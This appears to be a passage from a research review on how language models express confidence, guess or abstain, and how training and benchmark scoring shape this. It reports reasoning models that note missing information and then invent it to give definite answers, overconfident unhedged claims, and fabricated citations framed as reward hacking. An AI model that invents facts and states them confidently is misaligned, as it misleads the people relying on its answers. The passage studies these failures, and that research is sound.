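The best possible guesses would have been within range 56.8% of the time, and both groups came close to that. Better guesses therefore can't explain why the reasoning models had a quarter of the chat models' calibration error.

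Memorization might explain some of the difference. The life tables are public, and Michael and colleagues had another model check the replies for signs of them. It found clear use of specific values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two Claude models still had lower calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model. Size and generation are harder to rule out because the two groups were not matched on either.

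The advantage did not hold on every task. In another part of the study, the models read a short passage, a question and a prewritten answer that the prompt presented as their own, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the reasoning models, gave an average confidence of 96%, and its calibration error of 0.45 was worse than that of any chat model.

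### The hard-easy effect

On LifeEval questions that required a guess within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already reported it in language models, and found their confidence even less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

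The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. From the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, the actual chance of success rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. When confidence varies less than accuracy, it tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models, where overconfidence grew by less than 2 points for every 10 points of added difficulty, compared with about 7 in the chat models.

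The same effect distorts comparisons between older and newer models. A test with fixed questions gets easier for models as they improve. If their confidence stays the same, overconfidence shrinks and can turn into underconfidence, even though the models have become no better at judging themselves. Michael and colleagues' results on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test are an extreme case. GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, so it was overconfident by 50 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15. Average confidence differed by only 4 points, so almost all of the change came from accuracy.

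*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found the same thing in 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. On school science questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 34% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.50, while the largest answered 92% correctly and had an error of 0.02. But every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both of the study's tests. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was high enough to match their confidence.

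Tao and colleagues' figures probably have the same explanation. If the Qwen3 models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error. Without reasoning, that sum is between 90% and 93% for all six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model, which got a quarter of the questions right, would then have had about the same average stated confidence as the largest.

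The most capable models show the pattern on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models must also state their confidence. The least accurate model on its leaderboard gets 2.7% right and has a calibration error of 89 points, while the most accurate gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39. Higher accuracy alone could produce this drop, because a model that claimed 92% confidence in every answer would have an error of 89 points at the lower accuracy and 37 at the higher. But accuracy doesn't explain all the differences on the leaderboard. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, have errors of 20 and 51 points. The better calibrated of the two must have expressed a good deal of doubt, since it can't have claimed more than about 67% confidence on average.

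### Comparisons that accuracy can't distort

One way around the problem is to compare models on questions that they answer equally well. LifeEval came close to doing this, and its results favour reasoning models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models of increasing size on 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions on which they all agreed. The larger the model, the worse its Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. This is only a small counterexample to the view, because there were just three models and most of the questions were either very easy or far too hard for all of them.

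Another way to test this view is to use AUROC to measure discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Uniform confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the accuracy, so unchanging confidence can't explain a rising AUROC. This measure gives the view some support. In Tao and colleagues' study, the AUROC of stated confidence in the Llama 3.1 family rose from 0.60 at 8 billion parameters to 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.71 at 405 billion. Shen found values near 0.5 for models below 2 billion parameters and between 0.63 and 0.66 for the best larger ones. But Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right with an AUROC of only 0.51.

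The evidence is weaker when models must predict success before they try. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 programming tasks. These estimates resemble P(IK) for trivia, but the models had no special training to make them. All were overconfident. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend, but several non-Claude models still distinguished the tasks better than most Claude models did.

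Experiencing failure helped some models. In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline a series of programming jobs, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Half the jobs were beyond its ability. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more jobs and earned more, mainly because they became more cautious in general and only slightly because they got better at telling which jobs they could do. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others. The advantage that reasoning models had in LifeEval may therefore not extend to long tasks.

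### Confidence on request

Most of this evidence concerns confidence that researchers asked for. Michael and colleagues asked models for a probability that was "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer is correct. Tao and colleagues asked for a number and told models to hedge if they were unsure, so even their results on hedging describe what models do when instructed. Humanity's Last Exam also requires a stated confidence. P(True) requires asking a second question and works well only with examples, while P(IK) needs an added output and further training.

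Someone who asks a question in an ordinary chat window does none of this. The lawyer who asked about the notice period would see a percentage only if she requested one, and a model could do well on all of these tests and still answer "sixty days" without expressing any uncertainty.

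## The view that training and scoring, not size, decide how often models guess

People who hold this view accept that larger models know more and so lack an answer less often. But they argue that training determines whether a model abstains or guesses when it lacks an answer, and that developers have mostly rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues (three of the four authors were at OpenAI) made this case in a 2025 preprint, which they revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They explain why base models produce plausible falsehoods and why later training doesn't get rid of them.

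### Why pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

Suppose the training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would usually still make some, because writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Any base model can serve as a crude true-or-false classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. The share of false statements in the model's own writing then obeys:

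$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{misclassification rate}) \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, so the middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model's own text exceeds the threshold and how often the training text does. Training to predict text pushes δ toward zero.

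Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so it usually classifies them correctly. Because birthdays follow no such pattern, a model can't distinguish a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates if it wasn't in the training data. The model will often state a date anyway, because it imitates text that states dates.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. This lower bound applies to any calibrated model that learns from the same text, so adding parameters doesn't remove it.

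References to books and articles fit this account less well. Most publications appear repeatedly, on personal pages and in other papers, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That is plausible, but size could then matter, because a larger network can store more.

### Why tests reward a guess

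Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 10% sure of an answer expects a tenth of a point from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing gives it the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score lower than a fair one containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so the tests can shape models' behaviour even when nobody trains on them.

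Scoring models by accuracy can favour the less cautious one, as a comparison of two small OpenAI models shows. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
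| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompts contained only the questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When the prompts added that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Its abstention rate fell from 63% to under 2% with no change to its parameters, which is hard to explain if size or knowledge fixes how often a model abstains.

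### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score for answering is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

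| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points.) The model that told the lawyer "Sixty days; I'm 70% sure" should give that answer under the first rule and abstain under the other two. The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the first rule.

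To see whether scoring affects which improvements developers would adopt, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the fix made all four models look worse. Grok 4, for example, fell from 49% to 36%, although it also made far fewer errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

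The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Telling a model the penalty for errors changes how often it guesses, but doesn't ensure that it accurately estimates its chance of being right.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for every language model, as some researchers claim. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never make anything up. Pretraining doesn't produce such a system because it would imitate ordinary text poorly.

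Web search can supply facts a model lacks, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. Some searches will fail because the fact, such as an unlisted birthday, isn't available anywhere.

Deciding how heavily to penalize an error is harder. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and users seldom state a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to everyday use, but reply that stating the penalty at least makes clear what the model is being tested on. Training a model to respond to a stated penalty may be difficult, though. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt that failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

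The main weakness of this view is that a test can reward guessing without being the reason a particular model guesses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis lists both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues claim only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation methods.

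Their own figures suggest that the incentive is weaker than the theory implies. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy. In the four-model experiment, the published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions when the prompt included nothing about scoring, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%. The developers of both models faced the same accuracy leaderboards, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to reward guessing. This is stronger evidence that training matters than that public tests dictate the training.

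### Calibration before and after post-training

If training decides how a model handles uncertainty, the same model should behave differently before and after post-training. The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence matched accuracy closely in the base model and less closely after reinforcement learning. The model was the same size in both plots, so size doesn't explain the difference, but the plots cover only one long-superseded model and one type of question.

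Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison with six open-weight models and separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Earlier studies had changed both at once. This study tested each base model, then the tuned version with the same plain prompt, then the tuned version in its chat format, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the calibration error, calculated from token probabilities.

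| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning added 13 points to the average calibration error, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Tuning also raised accuracy by about 4 points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports a similar rise in calibration error in three more pairs of base and tuned models, but with little change in accuracy.

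In every family in this table, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one. The larger models were also 10 to 16 points more accurate, which would reduce calibration error even if their confidence hadn't changed. Among the base models, size made little difference, and the larger Gemma was worse calibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then looked for an *ownership bias*, meaning extra confidence in an answer because it appears to be the model's own. They showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. They measured confidence in three ways, and in each case it was higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn:

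- by 16 points for the probability the model gave to "true";
- by 18 points for a stated percentage;
- by 27 points for a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

The last of these corresponds to the "up to 26%" in the study's abstract. The gap varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

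The models rated all four options for each question. Since only one could be right, their confidence should have added up to 100%. The total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the models' own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared as their own. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions.

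The researchers filled in every option, so most of these answers were not ones the model had chosen. The two prompts for a stated percentage also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so position in the conversation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it is an easy way to improve how the model rates it.

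*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that suitable post-training can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely, so post-training doesn't have to cause poor calibration. Poor calibration also doesn't prove that a model guesses too often. To find out whether models guess, researchers need questions that knowledge can't help answer.

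### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built from 20 datasets, is the largest collection of unanswerable questions. It contains more than 35,000 of them, along with answerable questions to catch models that abstain too readily. In one unanswerable question, a dog's owner gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

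The questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the background information is incomplete, or the user's intention is unclear. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Their main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set with missing patient details. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Average recall barely differed between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Greater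 accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models abstained more on incomplete mathematics problems but less on questions about recent events.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built on. These were a version of DeepSeek R1 based on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, although neither model had changed size. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The models often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. Allowing s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed.

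To find out which stage of post-training was responsible, the researchers tested Tülu 3, whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. The series starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model.

| Stage of training | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Example responses | Better in most situations, but sharply worse when background information was missing |
| Human preferences | Further improvement in most situations |
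| Automatically checked rewards | Worse than after the previous stage |

The 70-billion-parameter series gave consistent results. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the first stage included few examples of questions with missing information, and that the last stage rewarded definite answers. This is the closest their study comes to testing the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. The two reasoning models are weaker evidence on that point because both learned from written examples of reasoning rather than directly from checked rewards.

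The first two stages of post-training mostly increased abstention, so post-training doesn't simply suppress it. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped every kind of model, with little increase in unjustified abstentions.

### How far to trust the size result

Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. If its errors were random and equally common in both directions, a true 10-point difference between two models' abstention rates would be measured as about 7.6 points. Such errors would make the effect of model size look smaller, but they would not hide a large effect.

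However, the mistakes may not be random. The judge's prompt, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints, includes the label for whether the question called for abstention. If the judge was biased toward that label, good and bad models would look more alike.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) audited AbstentionBench and concluded that the dataset's labels are also a problem, because combining such different situations under one yes-or-no label adds noise and shrinks the differences between methods. In the paper's tests, increasing model size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the abstention score by only a few points. The paper attributes this partly to noisy labels and partly to training, since what developers had trained the models to distinguish mattered more than size.

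### Newer models

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but several 2026 studies found similar patterns in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary chat versions and attributed the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, so too little reasoning doesn't explain their failure to abstain.

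*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pictures paired with instructions for a robot, many of which the robot should not simply carry out. GPT 5.4 and its smaller Mini and Nano versions abstained at broadly similar rates, and higher reasoning settings reduced abstention. Across six leading models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% when it could refer to more than one object.

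In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models answered multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and could abstain. Even when the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of these questions and the Gemini models on about 6%. Gaps this large between leading models, including two from the same company, suggest different training choices more than different abilities.

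The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that recognized the change would have abstained far more often, but abstention rose by only 5 points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Training may have made some of these models much more likely to abstain but not much better at choosing when to do it.

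### Does size matter when the training stays the same?

If guessing rates still rose or fell with model size when the training recipe stayed the same, that would count against this view. The ideal experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the same data and post-training, then test them on questions none of them could answer. Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from models within one family, whose training is similar but not always identical.

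Some of the evidence does show a trend. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models unanswerable mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The table shows how often they gave that reply.

| Model | Competition-style problems | Simpler word problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17% | 31% |
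| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% | 82% |

In both families with two sizes, the larger model abstained more often. But going from 8 billion to 14 billion parameters raised Qwen3's abstention rate by only 7 points on the harder problems and 2 on the easier ones. Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill-Llama 8B, which are the same size but were trained differently, differed by 30 and 49 points.

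Results from programming are mixed. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models for code that no one could write, either because the task was theoretically impossible or because it relied on something that didn't exist, such as a software package with a plausible name. Its cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated 46% of the time overall. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on invented names (80% against 79%). A larger model may have learned that a task is impossible, but it has no similar way of detecting that a package was never published.

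The clearest size trend comes from questions about pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL with blank or mismatched images. The standard model answered as though it had the right picture 45% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Most of the improvement came from blank images, where the problem is easiest to notice. This is evidence that size affects how often models guess, but it also counts against the fear that larger models guess more. After the researchers trained all three sizes to decline such questions, the rate was 9% to 11% at every size.

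## Whether a model's words match its internal confidence

Suppose a small model is unsure of 60 of its answers to 100 questions and hedges 30 of those 60, while a larger model is unsure of 20 and hedges 10. The larger model hedges a third as often because it knows more, but both models hedge half of the answers they are unsure of. If the larger model had hedged only 2 of those 20 answers, users would have good reason to complain. The number of hedges falls in both cases, so the first of the three views needs evidence about how sure the models were when they left the hedges out.

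Researchers call a model's wording *faithful* when the certainty it expresses matches the model's internal confidence. Unlike calibration, faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If a model has learned a myth and gives the same false answer every time, its wording is faithful when it states the myth without hedging. A model that picks a date almost at random and states it without hedging is unfaithful, even if the date happens to be right.

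### How researchers test faithfulness

Suppose someone asks a model when a treaty was signed, and it replies, "The treaty was signed on 3 March." To find out how sure the model is, researchers ask the same question ten more times. It answers 3 March five times, 8 March three times and 30 March twice. In the method that Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, adopt from earlier work, a second model checks which of the extra answers contradict the original sentence. Five of them do, so:

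$$\text{internal confidence} = 1-\frac{\text{contradicting answers}}{\text{extra answers}} = 1-\frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

The researchers then score how decisive the sentence sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and calculate the gap between the two numbers. The decisiveness scores in this table are illustrative.

| Wording | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The treaty was signed on 3 March." | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
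| "It was probably signed on 3 March." | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "It may have been 3 March, but I'm not sure." | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "The treaty was signed in March." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The faithfulness score is one minus the gap, and Liu and Cohan treat a score of 0.75 or more as relatively faithful. The flat statement scores 0.5, which is below that threshold, while the two hedged versions meet it. The last sentence has no hedge but scores 1, because none of the ten dates contradicts it. A model can therefore be faithful either by hedging or by claiming less.

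The measures of internal confidence and decisiveness are both rough. A model that gives 3 March half the time overall will often give it only three times in a set of ten answers, or as many as seven. If the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random, all ten answers will be identical however unsure the model is. How decisive an answer sounds depends on the reader, and people disagree widely even about what "possible" means. Token probabilities avoid the need for repeated sampling, but they have their own problems.

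### Hedges that nobody requested

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how often models volunteer uncertainty, but it is now mainly of historical interest. (Kaitlyn Zhou is not the Zhou who led the *Nature* study.) In 2023, the researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, about 5% of answers expressed certainty or uncertainty. The share rose to 16% when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when they asked the models to express their certainty.

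Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, certainty or both, 20% of answers included an expression of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% included a hedge. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged answers 68%, so the wording carried some information about accuracy. Six of the nine models used expressions of certainty more often than hedges. Two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, did the opposite, which is consistent with the first view. Two models are not much evidence, though, and Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues left the effect of size to later research.

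These figures show overconfidence, but they can't show that the models' words differed from their internal confidence. The researchers compared the words with the right answers and did not estimate internal confidence, so a model that had high internal confidence in its wrong answers would have produced the same 47%.

The study also examined where the confident tone comes from. The base version of GPT-3 and the version trained on example responses both hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often than it hedged, and the LLaMA-2 chat models showed the same pattern when compared with their base models. This fits the wider evidence that post-training can damage calibration. It also suggests that the people who rate replies may dislike hedges, which is a different cause from the accuracy scoring that Kalai and colleagues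 blame.

To check this, the researchers examined public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%, compared with 2.72%), so people seem to have preferred plain statements with neither.

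The bias was much larger in a reward model, a program that learns from such choices to score replies and then guides the training of a language model. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that opened in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to avoid both hedges and expressions of certainty, but to choose certainty if a prompt required one or the other, which is roughly how the nine models behaved.

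Raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts because the answers were worse, and counts of hedges can't rule this out, so the reward model's penalty on hedging may not come from raters' dislike of it. Capital cities are also among the facts a model is least likely to get wrong, so a hedge about one deserves a lower score than a hedge about an obscure birthday. The scores show that this reward model penalized hedging, but not that it did so where hedging would have been useful.

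### Does "probably" mean the same thing across tasks?

A hedge might be informative even if people misread it. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever, and only when, its internal confidence was about 90%, people who learned this could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges in such consistent ways, even if they differ from ordinary usage. For each phrase a model used to mark its confidence, they calculated the *marker internal confidence*, which is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where the phrase appears. If "probably" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its marker internal confidence is 0.7. They also treated the absence of any such phrase as a marker.

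They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, with a prompt that told the models to answer briefly and use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. They left out any marker that a model used fewer than ten times. The table describes their seven measures and gives the lowest and highest values among the 13 models.

| Measure | Range |
|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value is used to predict internal confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
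| The same error on questions from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one marker's value across datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation among different markers' values within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Agreement between datasets on the ranking of markers (1 is perfect) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation across datasets between markers' values and accuracy | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation across datasets between markers' values and how faithful the wording sounds to people | −0.66 to 0.68 |

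Both measures of variation are coefficients of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. If "probably" went with 60% internal confidence on one dataset and 90% on another, its coefficient would be 0.2, about typical for these models. The same model's "probably" therefore goes with somewhat different levels of confidence on different tasks. Part of this variation is related to question difficulty. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between markers' values and accuracy was above 0.6, so a given phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on easier datasets.

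A bigger problem is that different markers mean nearly the same thing. Within a dataset, their values bunched together, although the models' internal confidence ranged from 0 to 1. The markers' rankings agreed across datasets at 0.68 or higher in 11 of the 13 models, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for Qwen3 1.7B. With most of these models, a reader could learn something from the presence of a hedge but not much from whether it was "probably" or "perhaps".

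Liu and Cohan conclude that larger models use markers more consistently but don't distinguish between them any better. In the Qwen3 family, the error on a different dataset fell from 0.26 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.13 at 32 billion, while the variation among markers fell from 0.24 to 0.17. But GPT-5's error on a different dataset was 0.26, the same as GPT-5 Nano's and worse than GPT-5 Mini's 0.19.

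Both trends might have a simpler cause. If a larger model gives the same answer nearly every time, its internal confidence will be close to 1 for most sentences, whether or not they contain a hedge. Values bunched near 1 are easy to predict and hard to tell apart. Liu and Cohan checked whether a narrow range of internal confidence explained the bunching and found that it didn't. But two models with the same range can still differ greatly in how many of their sentences have confidence near the top of it.

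They also tried a prompt telling four of the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such a prompt makes a model's wording, as people interpret it, match its confidence more closely. Here it made the markers even harder to tell apart, reducing the variation among them from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and by less in the other three. Evidently, a prompt can make a model sound more suitably cautious without making it use the markers more precisely.

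### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Even a stated percentage may not measure the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a two-phase experiment modelled on studies of decision-making in animals. In the first phase, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to replace it with "I don't know". The first-phase prompts didn't mention this choice.

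Kumaran then measured how well each confidence signal predicted two things: whether the answer was right, and whether the model would stand by it. The difference between the two is the *decision–truth gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A signal that tracks only whether an answer is correct should have a gap near zero, because it can predict the model's decision only to the extent that the model withholds wrong answers. The table compares confidence stated on a ten-step scale with token probabilities, which Kumaran adjusted to improve their calibration.

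| | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Four chat models, AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Four chat models, median gap | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning models, median gap | +0.16 | −0.03 |

The chat models included GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and the reasoning models included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Token probabilities were available for only two of the four reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted what a model would do with its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

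Noise in stated confidence could explain such a gap. Suppose that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of whether an answer is correct, and that the model stands by any answer it rates above some cut-off. Stated confidence would then predict the decision almost perfectly, because the decision depends on it directly, but would predict correctness less well. To test this explanation, Kumaran statistically removed from stated confidence whatever it had in common with the token probabilities. If the explanation were right, only noise would remain. But in the chat models, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, though it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63).

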